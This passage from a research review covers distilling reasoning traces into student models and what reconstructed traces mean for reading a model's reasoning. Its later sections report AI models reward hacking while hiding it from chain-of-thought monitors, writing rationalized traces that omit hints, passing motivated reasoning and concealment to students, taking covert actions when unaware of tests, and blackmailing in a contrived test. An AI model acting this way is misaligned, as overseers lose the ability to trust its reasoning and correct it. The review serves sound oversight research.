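A reconstructed trace can still be as useful to a student model as the original. In *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation*, Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared the two using teachers whose reasoning is openly available. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter students on the same questions and final responses, changing only the reasoning. Students trained on reconstructions matched or beat those trained on the originals on several mathematics and science benchmarks.

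Shen and colleagues caution that the result does not mean the reconstructions recovered the teachers' actual reasoning. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote the reconstructions, and its simpler text may have suited a very small student better than the large teachers' traces. The researchers also tested each student only once per question. A larger student might make more use of whatever the reconstructions left out.

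Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026), in *CoT-Proxy*, left out the teacher's reasoning. They trained a student agent to reproduce the teacher's actions with its own reasoning block empty, while a second loss term kept its other output close to what it had written before training. When allowed to reason again at test time, the student reasoned in its own style but acted more like the teacher.

The table gives the share of tasks completed on AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated apps. The teacher was Qwen3.6-27B.

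| Student | Before training | Teacher's actions only | Actions and short summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7% | 18% | 35% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12% | 25% | not given |

Part of the student's style survived because the second term in the loss penalised changes to it. Still, the result separates reasoning style from skill more clearly than the experiments with damaged traces do, since the student had no teacher reasoning to imitate. Adding short summaries after the empty block nearly doubled the smaller student's success rate, so the actions alone did not convey everything useful in the teacher's reasoning.

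Training on answers alone was far less successful for Griot and colleagues. When they trained all of Qwen3.5-9B's parameters this way, its accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 86.6% for original traces, and nearly every response ran to the token limit. This is probably because a multiple-choice letter shows almost nothing about how anyone reached it, whereas a series of actions shows the order in which the teacher gathered and used information. Their training also lacked anything like the second term in *CoT-Proxy*'s loss to protect the student's existing abilities.

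### Preparing a model for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a habit only if the model sometimes uses it in a successful attempt. If a model backtracks in one attempt out of 1,000, and training samples four attempts per problem, as in Gandhi and colleagues' experiments, backtracking appears on only 0.4% of problems. If fine-tuning first raises the rate to 30% of attempts, backtracking appears on 76% of problems, and reinforcement learning has many more chances to reward it.

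Chae, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *One Missing Piece for Open-Source Reasoning Models*, built the Long CoT Collection for this purpose. They used GPT-4o, which rarely wrote more than 1,000 tokens of reasoning when simply asked to think step by step. For each new question, GPT-4o first wrote an outline modelled on examples of how a reasoning model organises its work, then expanded it one step at a time. This method resembles Peng and colleagues' use of skeletons, except that GPT-4o was not given the answer. Chae and colleagues then used the reference answers to remove incorrect traces, and 76% passed.

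The traces were slightly less accurate than DeepSeek-R1's, as graded by o3-mini, but more coherent from step to step. Given the results for shuffled and wrong-answer traces, that trade-off might benefit a student model that can already do the calculations.

Chae and colleagues then trained Qwen-2.5-0.5B with GRPO, with and without fine-tuning on the collection first. The table gives the improvement from reinforcement learning.

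| Starting point | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | +5.4 points | +5.6 points |
| Fine-tuned on the Long CoT Collection | +13.3 points | +11.5 points |

The gains were 2.5 and 2.1 times as large after fine-tuning, but it is unclear which feature of the traces helped, because the fine-tuned model had learned longer reasoning, new phrases, more habits and some mathematics all at once. It also had an advantage in earning rewards, because Chae and colleagues rewarded both right answers and reasoning close in length to o1-mini's, which is easier for a model that already writes long traces. They tested only a model with half a billion parameters, so the same fine-tuning may matter less for a larger model that already checks its work, as Qwen did in Countdown.

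Before reinforcement learning, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the collection improved its mathematics results mainly when it had 16 or 32 attempts per problem. This might help reinforcement learning by providing more right answers to reward, even if the model's first attempt is no better. *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary* draws a similar distinction. Training on a stronger model's traces is more efficient at extending the range of problems a model can solve with several attempts, while reinforcement learning does more to improve its first attempt.

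## What reconstructed traces mean for reading a model's reasoning

Developers read reasoning traces, or have another model read them, to notice errors and bad intentions. In *CoT Monitoring*, GPT-4o checked the reasoning of a stronger model, o3-mini, for reward hacking during programming tasks. Reward hacking is passing a check without doing the task, for example by making a test succeed whatever the program does. Reading the reasoning could be far more effective than watching only the model's actions and outputs.

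The practice depends on the trace showing what led to the model's decision. Suppose the prompt for the 7^100 problem includes a note saying that a professor got 12, and the model answers 12 because of the note. Its trace might take either of these forms.

An open trace might read, "100 = 12 × 8 + 4 and 7^4 leaves a remainder of 9, so I get 9. But the note says a professor got 12, so I'll answer 12." A rationalized trace might read, "The remainders repeat every 12 steps, and 100 = 12 × 8 + 6. So 7^100 leaves the same remainder as 7^6, which is 12."

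The open trace shows that the model defers to authority, but someone who reads the rationalized trace sees an arithmetic error and might respond with more arithmetic training, which would not fix the problem. Reconstruction can produce rationalized traces in large numbers because the writer already knows the answer the reasoning must reach.

### The argument and its premises

The case for concern runs as follows:

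1. The writer of the training trace knew the answer.
2. Its instructions told it not to say so.
3. The student learns to imitate the resulting text.
4. In use, the student sometimes leans toward an answer before it starts reasoning.
5. The student may therefore learn to present a justification of that answer as a derivation.

In reconstruction, the writer knows the answer by definition. Some developers are also known to tell the writer to hide this knowledge. Mendes and colleagues, for example, told their writer to reason as if it were solving the problem for the first time.

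There is also direct evidence of imitation. Lee and colleagues' students stated their answers earlier after training on answer-conditioned traces. In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher model the full solutions to 725 competition problems. This raised the share it solved within eight attempts from 76.4% to 95.9%, but the student it trained scored 56% on AIME 2025, compared with 66% for the baseline. The student models' attempts included phrases such as "the given solution", although the prompt contained only the question.

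They also let the teacher continue from each place where it and the student strongly disagreed about the next token, this time with an outline of the solution in the teacher's prompt. Within 16 tokens, 507 of the continuations referred openly to the outline, while 64 contained a recognisable correction. The teacher was scoring the student's own attempts, so the result applies to on-policy self-distillation and only indirectly to SFT on finished traces.

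A phrase like "the given solution" at least alerts the reader that the trace depends on the answer. An instruction to hide the answer removes that signal, and Peng and colleagues found that it does little to reduce the answer's influence on the trace. Filtering can have the same effect. If 100 traces all depend on the answer and 30 of them mention it, discarding those 30 leaves 70 that depend on it without mentioning it.

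Studies of models' internal activations support the fourth premise. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses the term *post-hoc reasoning* for cases where the answer is settled before the trace begins. On some reasoning tasks, a simple classifier could predict the final answer from the activations at that point. This shows that a model can start with an answer, though a model that leans toward one answer may still reach another while reasoning.

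The conclusion is an inference. A student rarely has a reference answer in its prompt, so it may learn only to guess early. That would lower its accuracy, as it did for Lee and colleagues, and need not involve concealment. The stronger conclusion holds only if the student carries the habit over to cases where something other than the question drives its answer, such as a hint, a preference or a reward.

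### Students that take on a teacher's motives

The closest evidence that such a habit can spread through SFT is in *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation* (Koghuashvili, 2026). Motivated reasoning here means building a case for an option the model already favours. The teacher was a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained to prefer gambles over guaranteed outcomes. When a rule required the guaranteed option, it sometimes chose the gamble anyway and wrote a justification for breaking the rule.

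Koghuashvili had this teacher and the original Qwen3.5-9B each write three sets of responses, then fine-tuned a separate Qwen3.5-9B student on each of the six sets.

| Training data | What the responses could teach |
|---|---|
| Dilemmas where either option was allowed | A preference for gambles, with no rule to break |
| Dilemmas where the guaranteed option was required | The preference, and excuses for breaking the rule |
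| 90% everyday tasks, 10% dilemmas with the same rule | The same, diluted |

Students trained on the motivated teacher's reasoning and answers became motivated reasoners. The effect also appeared in Gemma 4 12B IT and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. It could appear even after training on dilemmas where no answer would have broken a rule.

That last finding is the most worrying for anyone who filters training data, because those traces contain no violations to remove. It also complicates the link to reconstructed traces, because a student trained on traces without violations could have learned only the preference, then produced its own excuses when a rule conflicted with it. A mathematics dataset has a different answer for every problem, so there is no constant preference to learn, and only the habit of arguing backwards could transfer. Another difference is that the motivated teacher's preference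 came from training, whereas a model that reconstructs a trace is given the answer in its prompt.

The study is a short forum post on one kind of choice, using student models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. It shows that SFT can transmit motivated reasoning, but it gives little evidence of how often this would happen with an ordinary teacher or a different motive.

Other work suggests that students generally pick up traits from their teachers, and that checking answers does not prevent this. *Imprinting* (2026) tests this with 16,364 science, technology and mathematics questions and teachers that differ in how readily they accept harmful requests. The dataset keeps only questions that every teacher variant answered correctly at least once, and includes the first correct response from each of three teachers. The students therefore train on the same questions, with correct answers and no harmful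 requests or refusals. The paper concludes that distillation can shift a student's behaviour. Rejection sampling could pass on a teacher's traits in the same way, since it filters only on the answer.

*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) investigated traits that a version of Google's Gemini trained only with SFT had and other models lacked. Two of these traits, confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail in a contrived test, came largely from the model that wrote the SFT responses. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the responses removed the traits, but deleting the prompts did not.

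One possible explanation is subliminal learning, in which training on a model's output passes on traits unrelated to the content. It relies on teacher and student starting from the same weights, so it is less likely to explain the preference in Koghuashvili's Gemma and Llama students, whose Qwen teacher came from another model family. Those students probably picked up the preference from something visible in the responses.

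Concealment might transfer as well. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes students distilled from teachers with planted quirks. One teacher became peppier as a conversation went on. Its student could describe this quirk in detail, although the training data had only single exchanges, where the quirk cannot appear. For some quirks, the share of students' answers that admitted the quirk rose sharply during training and then fell. The paper hypothesizes that a student learns the quirk faster than it learns to conceal it. If so, a developer who questions a student only at the end of training could miss a quirk that an earlier version would have disclosed.

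These results matter more if SFT has a lasting effect on the finished model. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pre-training and SFT together, with later stages such as reinforcement learning contributing less. It cautions that this may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

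### Training pressure on the written reasoning

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), also gives figures on what happens when training discourages a model from writing about its reward hacks. To estimate how training affects a model's written reasoning, Google analysed a small training run that was not part of any production model.

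| Measure | Change over training |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | up 26% |
| Words in the reasoning that refer to hacking | down 61% |
| Share of reward hacks the reasoning did not mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who counted hacking-related words would have wrongly concluded that the model was behaving much better. If the solution features track the number of hacks, there would be 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks mentioned in the reasoning would fall only from 89 to 80, while hacks it didn't mention would rise from about 11 to 46.

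A comparison run supports the view that direct pressure on the reasoning was responsible. Once the training process no longer had access to the model's reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

The result fits earlier findings. *CoT Monitoring* found that adding a monitor of the reasoning to the reward produced better-behaved agents when the pressure was light. Under heavier pressure, agents learned to hide their intentions and kept hacking. According to the framework in *predicting when rl training breaks chain of thought*, this happens because some rewards conflict with transparent reasoning. If a hack still earns a reward and mentioning it incurs a penalty, hacking without mentioning it earns the most reward.

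All of this evidence comes from reinforcement learning, so it applies to reconstructed traces only by analogy. SFT gives a student examples to copy and does not reward it for hiding anything. The selection is similar, though, because a developer who discards traces that mention the reference answer also favours text that omits a real influence on the result. But the student in Google's run was hiding its own conduct, and a student trained on reconstructed mathematics has no such conduct to hide.

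One pipeline can also combine the two kinds of training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses cases in which Anthropic accidentally put such pressure on its models' reasoning. It warns that later models could partly inherit the obscured reasoning if their training starts with traces from the affected models. This is a prediction, but Koghuashvili's experiment, in which SFT students picked up a habit their teacher had acquired in earlier training, makes it more plausible.

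### Whether models mention the hints they use

Reasoning is faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. Researchers usually test this by asking a question with and without a hint, finding the cases where the hint seems to have changed the answer, and counting how many traces in those cases acknowledge the hint. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a 2025 Anthropic study of models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 found acknowledgment rates as low as 25% for some types of hint.

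*Lie to Me* (2026) extends the test to several families of reasoning models and finds that the rates vary widely between them. In every family, models acknowledged hints that applied social pressure, such as a user's stated opinion, less often than hints that involved breaking a rule. My professor's note in the remainder problem would be a social-pressure hint.

The overall rate also depends heavily on the judging method. A Claude Sonnet judge classified 69.7% of traces as faithful, meaning that they mentioned the hint, while a method based on keywords and a smaller model gave 82.6%. The two methods differed by 43 percentage points on hints that appealed to a user's opinion, so comparisons between studies with different judges are of little use.

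Which text the overseer reads also matters. Keyword counts in *Lie to Me* suggest that models often mention a hint in their reasoning but leave it out of their answer to the user. The counts are too crude to give a precise rate, but an overseer who sees only final answers, or a summary of the reasoning, would miss some of these cases.

Activations can reveal more than either text. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, trained classifiers on the activations of several model families. In some cases, a hint moved a model to a different option and the trace justified that option without mentioning the hint. The classifiers could often detect this even when the trace gave little sign of it, and some worked before the model had written any reasoning.

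None of these results shows that reconstructed traces cause models to leave hints out of their reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason mostly through reinforcement learning on its own attempts, and it still left hints out. Reconstruction may make the problem worse, but hint tests on finished models cannot show whether it does, because those models differ in too many other ways. Giving the same hints to Lee and colleagues' paired students would test this directly, since the students differ only in whether the writer of their traces saw the answer.

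### Writing traces with a safety policy in view

Developers have also used hidden information in the writer's prompt to make models safer. OpenAI introduced the best-known method, deliberative alignment, in 2024 and used it on its o-series reasoning models. It has four steps:

1. A model receives a user's request together with the text of a safety policy, and writes reasoning that applies the policy, followed by a response.
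2. A judge model that also has the policy scores the results, and the developer discards the poor ones.
3. The developer removes the policy from the prompt and fine-tunes the student on the request, the reasoning and the response.
4. Reinforcement learning follows, with the judge scoring responses without seeing the reasoning.

OpenAI hid the reasoning from the judge in the last step to avoid rewarding deceptive reasoning. That kind of pressure later caused problems in Google's run. OpenAI reported that the trained models resisted jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass safety rules) better than before and refused fewer harmless requests.

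The third step makes the same deletion as answer-conditioned generation, but the student is in a better position afterwards because a policy applies to thousands of requests. The student can learn the policy's contents and recall them when a new request arrives. It can't do this with a reference answer, which belongs to one problem and isn't supplied by the question. The reasoning also names the policy openly, so if the student misremembers a rule, an overseer can compare the trace with the policy and see the mistake.

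Later work found that the method also reduces unsafe behaviour other than complying with harmful requests, but doesn't eliminate it. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models with a policy against covert actions, such as lying or secretly breaking a rule. Across a range of tests unlike the training data, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and the researchers showed that this awareness reduced covert actions. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model believes its situation is real. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) traces the unsafe behaviour that remains after training to the base model, and uses this finding to make responses safer when the model is in use.

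Citing a policy doesn't guarantee that the reasoning applies it faithfully either. Koghuashvili's teacher was given the rule and sometimes produced arguments for not following it. The judge in the second step can remove such reasoning from the training data, but only when the argument is weak enough for the judge to notice.

### Useful traces that are not records

One reply to the whole argument is that a training trace does not have to record how anyone found the answer. Mathematicians write proofs in a different order from the one in which they discovered them, and students still learn from them. Shen and colleagues' student models did as well with reconstructed reasoning as with the teacher models' own, and Valmeekam and colleagues' models learned to find paths through mazes even when the training mazes were paired with traces from other mazes.

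This is right about training, and it also holds when an overseer reads a trace to find errors. The overseer can check whether 7^12 leaves a remainder of 1 without knowing how the writer arrived at 12, and a valid derivation stays valid even if someone worked it out backwards. But overseers also read traces to find a model's intentions, and they can't check those the same way, because a sound argument for an action can leave out the reason the model took it. Reconstructed traces are therefore less worrying in a model that only solves mathematics problems than in an agent with access to people's files.

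A trace can also affect the answer without describing what led to it. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) tracked models' confidence in their answers during tasks that require more judgement than calculation. Ordinary chat models rarely changed their answers after reasoning, so their traces often served as justification after the fact. Models distilled from a reasoning model's traces often changed their answers and depended heavily on the written steps. On this evidence, SFT on traces can make answers depend more on the written reasoning, which is good for oversight.

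But the same study found traces that influenced the answer while misdescribing the model's reasoning, and others that acknowledged a hint that had made no difference to the answer. In the rationalized trace about the professor's note, the false sum 100 = 12 × 8 + 6 may lead the model to write 12 at the end, and correcting the sum might change the answer. The trace still leaves out the note that caused the model to write the false sum.

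The amount of training may matter as well. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) trained transformers on simple tasks such as sorting, with traces included in the training data. Partway through, the models often gave right answers after wrong traces, even though they were learning the intermediate steps faster than the answers. With further training, the traces and answers became consistent. A developer who stops training early to save compute could therefore end up with a student model that seems to answer well but whose answers don't yet follow from its reasoning.

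Developers can also train for that connection directly. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, distinguish information that reaches the answer through the written reasoning from information that reaches it straight from the prompt, as the professor's 12 might. Their training favours the route through the reasoning. It made shortcuts and reward hacking easier to see in the traces, and in some settings it also made models less likely to follow a wrong hint.
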